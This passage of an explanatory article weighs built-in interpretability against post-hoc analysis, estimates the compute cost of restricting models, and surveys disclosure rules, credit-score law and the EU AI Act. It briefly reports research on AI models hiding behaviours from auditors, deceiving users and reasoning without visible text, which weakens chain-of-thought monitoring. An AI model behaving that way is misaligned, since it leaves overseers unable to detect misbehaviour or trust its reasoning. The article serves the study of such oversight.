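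Other researchers would rather improve the analysis of finished models. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from Oxford, proposes a system that a doctor or lawyer could use without understanding how AI works. The expert would ask about a model's behaviour, get an explanation in familiar terms and request a correction. The system would predict the correction's side effects before making it. This approach needs no change to how developers train models and could work on those already in use. But it is a plan made up of eight research questions, and it depends on the kind of analysis that helped only modestly in AuditBench.

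*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field, supports parts of both positions. It suggests that training a model purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards may not be the best strategy. It also reports that many attempts to design models with readable activity were not competitive and let overlapping features "sneak through" anyway. However researchers divide a network into parts, they still have to work out what each part does and test that explanation. The review warns that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

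The two approaches can also help each other. Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to stress-test models with built-in structure, which could mean searching Steerling's named concepts for leakage. Built-in structure could in turn make post-hoc explanations more accurate. Gao and colleagues also warn that built-in constraints can make training more expensive and harder to optimise.

Some researchers doubt that either approach can assure safety. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI and should be one of several layers of defence. One reason for doubt is that several explanations may fit the same network equally well, a problem that Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. This objection is weaker for an additive model, because its terms are the actual computation. But it is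 hard to express "does not deceive users" as a property of curves for age and income. The systems that might deceive users are also language models, and nobody has a competitive additive design for those.

The disagreement is partly about how much assurance people need. A method that finds half of all hidden behaviours is useful as one layer of defence, but it can't show that a model has none. A strict limit on interactions can rule out some kinds of behaviour, though only in models that most developers wouldn't use for general tasks.

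### What does a 2% higher loss cost?

Developers can express a drop in capability as the extra compute needed to recover it. In the ordinary next-token models that Guide Labs trained for comparison, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.06. If a restriction raises the loss by 2%, the restricted model needs 1.02^(1/0.06) times as much compute, or about 39% more, to match the unrestricted model's loss. The result is sensitive to the exponent, and the table covers roughly the range that Guide Labs measured.

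| Increase in loss | Extra compute, exponent 0.05 | Extra compute, exponent 0.06 | Extra compute, exponent 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| 2% | 49% | 39% | 33% |
| 5% | 165% | 126% | 101% |
| 10% | 573% | 390% | 290% |

A 2% penalty would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $139 million. If the developer divides the extra compute equally between a larger model and more training text, both grow by about 18%, so each answer also costs about 18% more to produce. If training compute in the industry triples every year, a developer who keeps to the original budget falls about three and a half months behind.

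By the same formula, the small bilinear language model described earlier would need about 22% more compute to match its ordinary counterpart. Stricter limits could carry a far larger penalty, as Guide Labs found when it removed the residual channel.

The conversion assumes that the restricted model improves with compute at the same rate as the ordinary one, and that the rate measured on small models holds at the developer's scale. If loss is approaching a floor, the curve flattens and catching up takes more compute. At an exponent of 0.03, closing a 2% gap in loss takes 94% more compute. The developer also needs enough additional training text of similar quality.

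Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as scores at the frontier. Developers can therefore partly compensate for a higher loss with better training after the main phase. But two models with the same loss may differ in particular skills, and limiting interactions is most likely to harm performance on tasks that combine many facts.

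Post-hoc analysis avoids this drawback because the original model stays in use, but its account of the model can be very incomplete. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from 16 million learned features. The modified model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By the formula above, training with a tenth of the compute gives a loss about 15% higher. The features therefore left out much of what made GPT-4 capable, and a safety problem could be in the part they left out.

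Using 39% more compute to bring a restricted model's loss back down could also undo part of the restriction's benefit. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning without writing out their steps. A restricted model may regain that ability as its loss falls, depending on how strictly the design limits what the network can combine.

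### Who would pay?

A developer who restricts a model bears all the disadvantages, while many of the benefits go to other people. Customers can easily tell when a model is less capable or more expensive, but not when it is less likely to contain a hidden rule. If every developer accepted the same restriction, none would fall behind the others, but each has a reason to wait for the rest to act. Guide Labs says that interpretability has little downside. If that were true, competition would be much less of an obstacle, but the company has not run the comparison that would test it.

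Competition already puts pressure on less demanding forms of oversight. In September 2026, safety researchers argued that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI published its study of the problem two months later, with Pachocki as one of the authors.

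Publishing measurements is a much smaller sacrifice than restricting a model, but it can also help rivals. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. draganover wants all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' ability to reason without writing anything down changes with perplexity.

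*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a broader set of disclosures. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching harm, and proposes publishing an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Similar reports on restricted models could include the loss of an unrestricted model trained in the same way, so that buyers and regulators would know how much the restriction raises the loss.

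Regulators could go further and set a minimum standard for all developers. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A rule based on that principle could require developers to show that an auditor can still detect specified kinds of misbehaviour, but let them choose between restricting the network, preserving written reasoning and improving post-hoc tools. AuditBench suggests that developers would currently find this difficult to show for any leading model.

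Buyers can act without waiting for a law. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that purchasing contracts could require vendors to make high-stakes decisions traceable, and that insurers could assess how a model might fail before they cover it. They acknowledge that the necessary tools and trained staff don't yet exist at scale. The contracts would also need precise wording. If a contract only required an "interpretable" model, a vendor could supply one with named concepts and a large residual channel. A more useful contract would state the highest interaction order, the scale on which the terms add up, and whether any information can bypass the named inputs.

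### Credit scores, clinical scores and the law

For some tasks, developers would give up little by restricting the model. Doctors have long used a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It adds up one or two points for each risk factor, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or an earlier stroke. A doctor can calculate it by hand and see why a patient scored 4. When European cardiologists decided in 2024 to stop counting female sex as a risk factor, they could remove that point without changing the rest of the score. More accurate restricted models can also compete with unrestricted ones in medicine, as the pneumonia model did, although doctors still have to correct misleading patterns in the data.

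Traditional credit scorecards work in the same way, and US law gives lenders a reason to keep using them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low, and the reasons must accurately describe factors it considered.

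The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable method for choosing the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who were at or just above the cut-off, then reports the largest shortfalls. In the table's invented example, an applicant needs 145 points and has 95.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
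|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Current debt | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The lender would report missed payments and a short credit history. With an additive model, it can find these reasons by subtraction alone. With pair terms, it must decide how to split some of the points between two factors. An unrestricted model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, so US law does not require a restricted model. But the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the reasons, and post-hoc scores can be misleading when interactions cancel out.

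The EU's AI Act doesn't require a restricted model either. It classifies as high-risk systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output or stopping them. It also mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post-hoc explanations.

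The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A lender that chooses an additive model would still have to address this bias, since readable weights did not eliminate it in the apartment experiments.
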